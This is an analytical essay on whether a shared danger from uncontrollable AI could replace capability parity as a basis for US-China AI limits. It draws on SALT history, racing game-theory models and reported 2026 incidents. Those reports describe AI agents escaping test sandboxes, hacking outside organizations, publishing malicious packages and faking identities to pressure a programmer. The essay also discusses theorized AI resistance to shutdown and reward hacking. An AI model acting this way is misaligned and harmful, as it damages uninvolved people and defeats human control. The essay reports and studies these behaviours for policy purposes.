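# Shared exposure to uncontrollable AI as a substitute for capability parity

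## Parity in arms control and the argument from shared danger

In arms control, states that might one day fight each other agree to limit their weapons. Much of the theory comes from the nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Many people concluded from those negotiations that rivals can agree on limits only when they have parity, meaning rough equality in the strength the limits would cover. Otherwise, the weaker state does not want an agreement that keeps it behind, and the stronger state thinks it would give up more than it gets.

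Artificial intelligence (AI) fits that picture badly. The United States and China lead the field, but as of December 2026 American companies build the strongest systems, and the best Chinese ones trail by some months. If limits on AI required parity, they would have to wait until China caught up or the United States stood still, and Washington has no obvious reason to want either. This has led to interest in whether a shared danger could instead be the basis for an agreement between unequal powers. If an AI system escaped human control, the harm might fall as heavily on the state that was ahead as on the state behind.

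### Unequal ceilings and the demand for equal ones

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based and submarine-based long-range missile launchers for five years, at a different level for each country. The figures below come from the official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), except for bombers, which the agreement did not cover. The bomber figures are White House staff counts from the National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, a set of talking points from 1972.

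| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers (frozen) | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers (ceiling) | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines (ceiling) | 44 | 62 |
| Long-range bombers (no limit) | about 450 | about 190 |

Either side could exceed its signing level of submarine launchers only by scrapping an older launcher for each new one, so the totals would stay close to where they began, at about 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet. White House staff expected criticism for accepting a Soviet lead of more than a third, and they prepared a response in their notes. The United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, and its next missile submarine was years off. Soviet yards were turning out eight or nine submarines a year and might have put more than 1,000 missiles to sea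 within five years. A freeze therefore interrupted Soviet programs and hardly affected American ones. The agreement also limited neither warheads nor bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States was ahead in both. American engineers had learned to fit one missile with several warheads, each aimed at its own target (MIRVs), and were about to raise the Minuteman missile force from some 1,100 warheads to about 2,100.

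SALT I is weaker evidence than it first appears that unequal powers can agree, because the two sides had different strengths. The side that accepted a disadvantage on one measure was ahead on others.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and a deep skeptic of détente, did not think the other columns made up for it. Michael Krepon, an arms control scholar, tells the story in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). Jackson knew that the Senate would approve the 1972 accords, which only two senators voted against, so he aimed at the next treaty. His amendment asked the president to seek one that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet limits. "What is wrong with parity," he asked in debate, if it meant the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles? When told that American technology was better, he answered that "technology cannot substitute for numbers,"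 as quoted in an article in the Congressional Record (1972). The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972.

Equal numbers became the norm from then on. In a 1974 letter to Senator Henry Jackson, President Nixon listed the numbers of forces on both sides among the American negotiating aims, with allowance for throw weight, the payload a missile can lift. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, and to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. Because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States never ratified the treaty, but it kept to the terms until 1986. The 1991 START I treaty also set equal overall limits, of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads.

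Equal ceilings did not settle whether the two sides were equal. In *The United States and SALT*, a 1979 broadcast debate held in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, opponents of SALT II argued that the treaty only appeared to be equal and failed Jackson's test. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I for Nixon, wrote in *The Detente Dilemma*, a memoir extract in TIME, that by 1973 the Soviets had reached parity in delivery vehicles and superiority in throw weight. The White House notes of 1972 had put the United States ahead in the characteristics that mattered most, including warheads. These judgments describe much the same arsenals a year apart. In practice, parity was a political judgment about what to count, and a government could reach agreement on it abroad and still fail to persuade critics at home.

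### Vulnerability without equal numbers

Two states are mutually vulnerable when each can destroy the other, even if one has several times as many warheads. This condition did not depend on the ceilings under dispute. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, Robert McNamara (1967), then secretary of defense, defined the American concept of "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He estimated that 400 warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200, so past a certain point extra weapons changed very little about what a war would do.

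Mutual vulnerability still requires each side to have a minimum of strength, since enough weapons must survive a first strike and get past the other side's defenses. This is why missile defense alarmed McNamara. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, he lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on how defenses would drive the arms race. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Five years later, the ABM Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors, later cut to 100, which was too few to protect a country.

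The same archive's history quotes the scientist Paul Doty, who called mutual deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live" and added that it had worked. Yet neither superpower would accept an "inferior" position, and both kept looking for an advantage. American officials had understood mutual vulnerability for years when the Senate took up Jackson's amendment, but senators still voted for equal numbers. The shared danger made an agreement worth having, and it may have made an unequal one tolerable for five years, with a right to leave on six months' notice, but politicians still cared whether the numbers were equal. Anyone who hopes that a shared danger from AI will substitute for parity has to explain what would be different from the nuclear case.

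### What it would mean to lose control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how this can happen in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Developers train AI partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system earns a reward for behavior they want. The reward only approximates what people care about, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules. Training also shapes what a system does while leaving its reasons largely unknown. Many different aims can produce the same good behavior in training but lead to different behavior afterwards, and some current systems can tell when they are being tested and behave accordingly. A system could do harm without being conscious or hostile, simply by seeking resources that people need.

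Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The concern is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligent system would anticipate attempts to switch it off, since being switched off would defeat almost any aim it had, and that it could prevent this by copying itself across the internet, breaking into critical systems or persuading people to leave it on.

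At the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to call artificial intelligence in general "super intelligence", according to a White House statement reported in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). An official text that uses the phrase may therefore be about ordinary software.

### The argument in six premises

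Two rivals have shared exposure if losing control of AI anywhere would harm them both. Shared exposure can substitute for parity only if all of the following are true.

1. Loss of control over an advanced AI system is possible.
2. It would harm both states, whichever of them built the system.
3. Both governments believe this.
4. The belief outweighs each government's wish to win the race.
5. The belief lasts for as long as the agreement has to.
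6. It can support terms that both sides can check.

The first premise does not require that catastrophe be likely, only that the chance be large enough to matter given the stakes. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard in the same year to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. The second premise involves comparing the leader with the laggard, because a disaster can hurt two countries without hurting them equally.

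From the third premise on, the argument concerns governments rather than machines. A real danger will not produce an agreement if no one in office believes in it, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. The fourth premise seems the most doubtful. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but that both have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action very difficult. A government could accept the first three premises and still keep racing. Researchers use formal models of racing to study how much the prospect of a common disaster changes that choice.

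The last two premises would matter even if governments were thoroughly frightened. Their fear has to last through changes of leadership and long periods when nothing goes wrong, and it has to concern something inspectors can see. The 1972 agreement relied on each side's own means of observation, barred interference with them, and forbade deliberate concealment. That arrangement suits missile silos, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, "escapes easy counting". This makes any agreement on AI harder to check, whatever its basis. It also makes parity harder to define, which gives negotiators a further reason to look for a substitute.

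Shared exposure resembles mutual vulnerability in that neither requires equal strength. They differ in the source of the danger, which ought to help the argument. Nuclear vulnerability depends on a rival's decision to attack, so a state can hope to escape it by deterring the rival, disarming it or building defenses. With AI, a state is also endangered by its own program, and no one has to decide to attack. Even a state with no advanced AI would be exposed. Shared exposure also involves no threat, unlike some strategists' proposals to secure restraint by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, which is deterrence in the older sense. It gives a state some reason to be careful even if its rival is not, though care at home does not protect it from a system that escapes abroad.

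### How the argument developed

Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the Navy, put an early version of the argument from shared danger to the American military in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Danzig accepted the reasons for seeking technological superiority but denied that superiority amounts to security. Superiority strengthens deterrence, but deterrence works on people deciding whether to attack, so it "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". New technologies also spread soon after their invention, so each advance puts dangerous systems in the hands of others, whose safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded. Danzig therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to raise the risk of accidents, and he thought keeping "humans in the loop" offered little protection and would offer less over time.

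Danzig wrote that pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation released by accident elsewhere "could become as much our problem as theirs". He concluded that the United States should help its opponents control their own technology through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. This is a modest form of the second premise. Danzig had in mind many kinds of military accident, most of them survivable, and his argument did not require a superintelligence or that every country suffer alike. That modesty makes the case easier to believe but gives states less reason to reach agreements, since they have put up with many survivable accidents for the sake of being ahead.

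*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argued that there was no AI arms race but that belief in one was still dangerous, because competitors who think they are racing may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. It listed loss of human control among the risks.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, moved the argument from accidents to incentives. In "AI Is Not an Arms Race", published by TIME on May 31, 2023, Grace described the classic arms race, in which two sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gains on the other, but neither dares stop because the one that stops loses. That trap depends on one side being able to get ahead and win. With AI, Grace wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case rushing can be the losing move even for a selfish player. Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice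 with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person reasons that although the ice might break, Bob may sprint anyway, so it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob.

Grace argued that whether racing is a mistake depends on how much safety a slower pace buys, how far one party's precautions protect the others, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger grows as more parties speed up, and how the others respond. These factors could in principle be estimated, and a hawk and a dove might disagree only about them. Three years later Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answered the most common objection, which is that companies and countries plainly are racing. People can play chess energetically at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their behavior is evidence of what they think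 the prizes are for, and they may be wrong. If the incentives do favor restraint, diplomacy between governments has to correct a mistaken belief, which is a smaller task than changing what each side stands to gain.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues brought the idea into the study of international relations. They name three dangers for a state that races to superintelligence.

One is being overtaken. At most one party can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

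War is another danger. A race would speed up military AI and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and it might tempt governments, perhaps the weaker ones first, to automate the launch of nuclear weapons. Because outsiders cannot easily measure AI, each side could misjudge the balance and go to war expecting to win. Fear of a sudden shift in that balance would increase the danger, especially fear that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or build a missile defense that stops every missile. The paper considers it unlikely that either country would strike a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that still seems theoretical, but says the risk would probably grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a point of tension.

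Unlike past arms races, a race to build powerful AI carries the danger of losing control of the technology. Powerful AI is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety. A race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for rivals to work together. The outcome also depends on the least careful developer, who can undo the caution of all the others.

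Rendall and colleagues also respond to the best-known argument for racing. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay well ahead, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment. He accepts that control might fail, but treats this as a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms. It also assumes Washington would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The objection has force against a particular government but is less decisive against the general idea, because a country with a large lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken than one with a close rival.

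"No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI [artificial superintelligence]," they write. This is close to a statement of shared exposure, but they draw cautious conclusions from it. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would defeat limits on capability, and they put more hope in sharing safety research. Their precedent is the United States' Cold War decision to give the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Sharing such information requires little sacrifice and no parity. A treaty that stopped the leader from building more would require a much larger sacrifice, and neither Danzig, Grace, nor Rendall and colleagues show that a common danger could persuade the leader to accept it. Nor do they set out to prove the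 premises about durable belief and checkable terms.

### The danger that rivals do not share

The fear that most often drives the race is that the other side will build superintelligence, keep it under control, and use it. Washington and Beijing do not share this danger as they would share the danger of uncontrollable AI, because one state would gain what the other lost. Unless something offsets it, this fear gives each side a reason to hurry. It also revives the old demand for parity, since a state that is behind and worried about domination will not agree to stay there.

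Progress in safety would also affect the two fears differently. A reliable method of alignment, shared freely, would reduce everyone's risk of losing control. It would not reassure a country whose rival is ahead, and might alarm it, because the rival could now rely on its AI. A leading country that believed it had solved alignment would also lose its main reason, under this argument, to accept limits, so shared exposure can support restraint only while both sides doubt that they can control their AI.

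Public statements tend to combine fear of losing control of AI with fear of falling behind a rival. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", ABC News reported. A government can consistently hold both fears, but they are reasons for opposite policies, so what it does depends on which it gives more weight. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. An official who reasoned that way would already accept that the danger was real and shared.

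## Who would be harmed if an AI system escaped control

The argument from shared exposure is strongest if an escaped AI system would harm both rivals about equally. A lagging country would have little reason to bargain over the leader's accidents if they mainly hurt the leader, and the leader would have less reason to be careful if they mainly hurt countries with weak defenses. How evenly the harm would fall depends a great deal on how severe the accident is.

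### Four degrees of severity

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts cases by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. A "deviation" causes harm or inconvenience too small to threaten a nation. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, though perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control causes the most severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction. The table splits the mildest cases by whether the harm spreads beyond the company where it began, because that also matters between rival states. Its first two rows draw on events of 2026, and the last two are judgments about things that have not happened.

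| | Hit first | Hit hardest | Able to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident inside one company | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Intrusion into outside computer systems | Whoever the AI reaches, in any country | Organizations with weak security | The developer, and any victim that notices |
| Damage to infrastructure or finance across borders | Operators of the affected networks | Countries that rely on those networks and have few fallbacks | Governments and companies with strong defenses |
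| Permanent loss of control | Possibly the developer's own country | Everyone | No one |

In July 2026, OpenAI, a leading American developer, had an accident that began in the first row and ended in the second. The company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke out of their test environment into OpenAI's own network, where they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, postponed some of its most important training runs and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. If the accident had stopped there, it would have harmed no foreign country, and OpenAI's competitors would have gained some time.

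The agents also entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories, and reached a customer of another cloud company. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and concluded that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

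### The test incidents of 2026

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. The tests required a model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

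In one case the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that had nothing to do with the exercise, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The third victim was an unrelated company that Claude found while scanning about 9,000 targets. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

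In July, Anthropic initially judged these cases to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgment and disclosed a fourth case, from January. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. It also found that they had pursued no goal beyond the exercise, had not coordinated with other agents and had not tried to hide what they had done. Two newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated reruns, compared with about 80 percent for the worst of the earlier models.

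Meta announced a similar case on August 6. The company blamed a misconfiguration that had let its model onto the internet, where the model exploited a weakness in another company's service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Meta promised a report once it finished investigating.

On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a fictional target had again shared a real company's name, and that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google said Gemini had misidentified the three websites as part of its test (*Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). The company contacted the victims and said that its testing partner had changed its procedures.

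That partner was Irregular, an outside firm that also worked on the Anthropic and Meta tests. A spokesperson for Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues were behind the incidents at the different companies. The incidents are therefore better understood as one recurring fault than as three independent discoveries, and they give little idea of how often a model would escape a properly sealed test. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence on that point because its agents had to defeat the barriers around them.

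The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in late July while testing American models, which it had deliberately given internet access and run with some safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. One agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it thought that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm in them had depended on human vigilance.

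In this incident, American companies had built the models, a British agency was running them, and the targets were people who happened to maintain a piece of public software. Being in another country gave no protection in the other incidents either, because programmers everywhere install packages from public registries, and a company with the same name as a fictional one could be in any country.

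Good security protected people, which is a reason to doubt that harm at this level would be equal across countries. Claude got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and the registry's automatic defenses removed its malicious package. States whose companies and agencies maintain good security would suffer less than others. Anthropic did not name the organizations its models entered, so outsiders cannot tell how the harm was divided among countries. The harm was small, comparable to what governments tolerate from ordinary criminals every week.

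The delay in finding the cause is more worrying. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. If the victim had been a Chinese bank or ministry, officials in Beijing would not have known during those days whether it was an accident or an American attack. The reaction to a minor loss of control could then cause more harm than the incident itself.

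### Damage on a national scale

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, lists dangers to both China and the United States, including cyberattacks that paralyze critical infrastructure and a market crash caused by AI-powered trading. Sullivan is describing cyberattacks by terrorists, but an uncontrolled AI system could do the same kind of damage. Banks and supply chains connect the two economies, so a collapse in either would hurt the other.

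It is hard to say whether the leader or the follower would be hurt more. The leader has probably handed more of its economy over to AI, so more of it can fail, but it also has better AI for defense. OpenAI's conclusion from July was that safeguards must work as fast as the agents. However, a defender may not need the best model. Hugging Face fought off OpenAI's agents with the help of a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

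An escaped AI system could do different political damage in China and the United States even if the physical damage were the same. The Center for American Progress points out in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. An American administration might lose the next election over the same chaos, but the constitution would survive. Beijing might therefore be more frightened than Washington, even if it expected less physical damage.

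### Where harm is most equal

If an uncontrolled AI system killed everyone, it would make no difference whose laboratory built it. Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligence beyond human control might put itself at the head of the international order, and they call the contest to build one a race "that all humanity could lose". If people survived a permanent loss of control, the harm might be less evenly spread. The system might, for instance, keep some trace of its makers' preferences and treat their country better than others, but a government would be rash to count on that.

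The evidence is thinnest for loss of control. No one has seen a permanent case, and the argument for expecting one rests on theory, surveys of experts and extrapolation from much milder failures. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, lists four extreme risks that worry governments across very different political systems. Three of them (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and mass manipulation) mostly involve people misusing AI. The article calls the fourth, an autonomous system that its operators cannot predict or control, the most debated and the hardest to define.

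A negotiator has to choose between citing documented incidents, which did little harm and affected some parties more than others, and citing an outcome that would harm everyone equally but that a skeptical official can dismiss as speculation.

### Exposure and influence

Two states may be equally exposed to a failure of AI control, meaning they would suffer equally from it, but have unequal influence over how likely it is. The state that leads in AI has far more influence because its companies train the strongest systems first. They therefore create most of the present risk, and they can also reduce it. For example, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble.

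American officials can also force companies to answer questions. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face incident. Foreign governments had to rely largely on what the company chose to publish. *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), from Thailand's cyber emergency team, ThaiCERT, relayed OpenAI's announcement that the incident had affected more outside organizations than the company first reported.

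China is much more powerful than Thailand, but its regulators also cannot inspect an American AI company or order it to delay a release. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably worries less about its own laboratories, which it believes it controls, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. The think tank proposed that American officials open talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and let the Chinese side ask questions, which would at least have given Beijing a better understanding of the danger.

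The imbalance makes an agreement harder to reach. A country that is behind has good reason to want limits on the leader but little to offer in exchange, because slowing its own weaker programs removes only a small part of the danger. The leader can lower the risk a good deal by regulating its own companies, and may not see why it needs a treaty.

### When the laggard endangers the leader

The leader has this much influence only while the dangerous systems are its own. A laggard desperate to catch up may skimp on testing, and one of its systems could then escape and harm the leader. The laggard's companies may also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

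China has put open models at the center of its international AI strategy, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown in July. Washington has mostly complained that Chinese open models copy American technology, and as of September it had exempted these models from the framework it applies to American releases. A Chinese model could therefore run in American data centers under fewer restrictions than an American one. If it escaped control there, the first people harmed would probably be Americans.

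How serious this is depends partly on the capability gap. If Chinese systems trail by some months, American developers will usually encounter a given kind of failure first, and others will have some time to strengthen their defenses, though this helps only if they use it. Hugging Face's experience also shows that open models can help with defense, since the victim of an American accident could defend itself without asking an American company for help.

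If an AI system that escaped the laggard's control could also harm the leader, the leader has a selfish reason to help make the laggard's systems safer. The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries publish their research on alignment and control. It suggests that the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese models would then be less likely to go wrong. The shared risk also gives the laggard bargaining power, because it can promise to test its models properly or hold back the weights of the most dangerous ones, which the leader wants but cannot impose.

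### Doubts about catastrophe

Some researchers doubt that AI is heading for the top of the scale. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set by how fast people and organizations change. They reject the view that a superintelligence would easily overcome these limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

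Their 2026 essay also questions forecasts of explosive progress, which often depend on AI automating AI research. Most tests of whether AI can do this use tasks where success is easy to check, and AI has advanced rapidly on those tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between that progress and AI's performance on open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They still take the possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly. The Center for American Progress notes that one leading company says AI is already helping to automate the development of its successors.

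The argument about bottlenecks seems stronger for AI's benefits than for its harms. A hospital has to decide to adopt a new tool, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators, whereas Claude and Gemini broke into companies that had not decided to adopt anything. Still, slow human institutions did some good in 2026. The programmer who refused the malicious code was the sort of bottleneck that Kapoor and colleagues have in mind.

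If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the argument from shared exposure loses its strongest support. What remains would be mid-sized harms, which fall unevenly. Kapoor and colleagues want resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, to become central to managing AI risk. That could make the harms more uneven, because a country that hardens its own banks and power grid mainly protects itself. A government that had done this well might also feel less need for an agreement with a rival.

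The usual reply is that an unlikely catastrophe can still deserve most of the attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestrained development carried a 20 percent chance of a disaster people could recover from and a 1 percent chance of permanent loss of control, and that a government judged the permanent loss 100 times as bad. If the recoverable disaster counts as one unit of harm, it adds 0.2 units to the expected loss, while the permanent loss adds 1 unit, five times as much. The chance of permanent loss would have to fall below 0.2 percent before the recoverable disaster mattered more.

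This is a good reason not to ignore small chances, but it makes policy depend heavily on a probability that nobody knows well. Informed people could put the chance of permanent loss at 10 percent or at 0.01 percent, and the expected loss would differ a thousandfold. The calculation also favors restraint only if restraint would lower the chance. And an official who fears China more than AI can apply the same reasoning to a small chance of permanent domination by a rival.

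## How a shared catastrophe changes the incentives in a race

Researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out how bad losing control of AI must look to a government before restraint becomes a better choice than racing. They assign each outcome a number for how much a state values it, then look for Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing only its own decision. Most of the numbers are guesses, so the models are better at showing which conditions favor restraint than at predicting what Washington or Beijing will do.

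### Why close races are dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it fails, the result is a disaster.

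A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on its enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0.4 values a rival's success at 0.6.

Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is. To overtake the leader, the laggard must set its safety level below the leader's by at least the capability gap between them. If the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the laggard must go down to 0.3, which gives it a 30 percent chance of building a working AI. At maximum enmity, the leader's success is worth nothing to the laggard, so the laggard takes the gamble, and the leader has to drop some precautions to stay ahead. This continues until the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by the enmity, when the laggard no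 longer gains by overtaking. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level settles at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level to 0.4. If the teams are equally capable, the safety level is zero.

In a race of this kind, rivals take the greatest risks when their capabilities are closest, so governments that waited for parity before negotiating would be negotiating at the most dangerous moment. This is a problem for the traditional view of arms control, in which equal ceilings became the norm for missiles.

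Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. They considered two teams at maximum enmity, whose capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. They calculate that the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. Halving the enmity cuts the last two figures to 19 and 23 percent. A team has little reason to skimp on precautions when it doesn't know where it stands, but a strong reason when it learns that its rival is just behind.

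In the model, a disaster and a loss to a rival are both worth zero at maximum enmity, so a disaster can never be worse than losing to a hated rival. This is an important limit for studying shared exposure, because it leaves out the possibility that a government might fear catastrophe more than defeat by such a rival.

### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility of a shared catastrophe. Two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state values winning safely at 1 and a safe win by its rival at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. Loss of control is worth −C to both states, whichever of them caused it. If W is 1 and C is 3, defeat is worth 0 and loss of control is worth −3, which is three times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

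If a pausing state wins, its AI is certain to be safe. If a racing state wins, it keeps control of its AI with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85. They base the 15 percent risk of losing control loosely on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale.

Racing also improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is small, luck matters less and a slight lead almost settles the contest. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds by e^B, where e ≈ 2.718 and B = (1 − s)/σ. If s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds are multiplied by about 4.5. At parity, racing while the rival pauses therefore raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

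Consider first a state whose rival is pausing. Let q be its chance of losing if it pauses too, p its chance of winning in that case (so p + q = 1), and r its higher chance of winning if it races. Racing brings an extra r − p chance of victory, and each victory is worth W more than defeat. But every time the racing state wins, it runs a risk of 1 − s that it will fall from 1 to −C, a drop of 1 + C. It does better to pause when the added danger is at least as large as the added gain:

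r(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W(r − p)

The definition of B implies that 1 − p/r = q(1 − e^(−B)), so the condition becomes:

**C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1**

If the rival is racing, a pause offers less protection, because the rival may win and lose control anyway. The pause helps only in the cases where the careful state still wins, and there are fewer of those. Call its chance of winning in this position t. By pausing, the state gives up a p − t chance of victory, which is now worth only sW because racing might have ruined it. In return it avoids the risk of catastrophe whenever it does win. It pauses when t(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ sW(p − t), which works out as:

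**C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1**

(An intermediate line of the paper's appendix contains a sign error, but both final conditions are correct.)

Combining the two conditions for both states gives four outcomes. In what Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, only a mutual race is stable. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so each side pauses only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, only a mutual pause is stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

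The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states, with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. Each number is the value of an outcome to one of the states.

| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Outcome | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |

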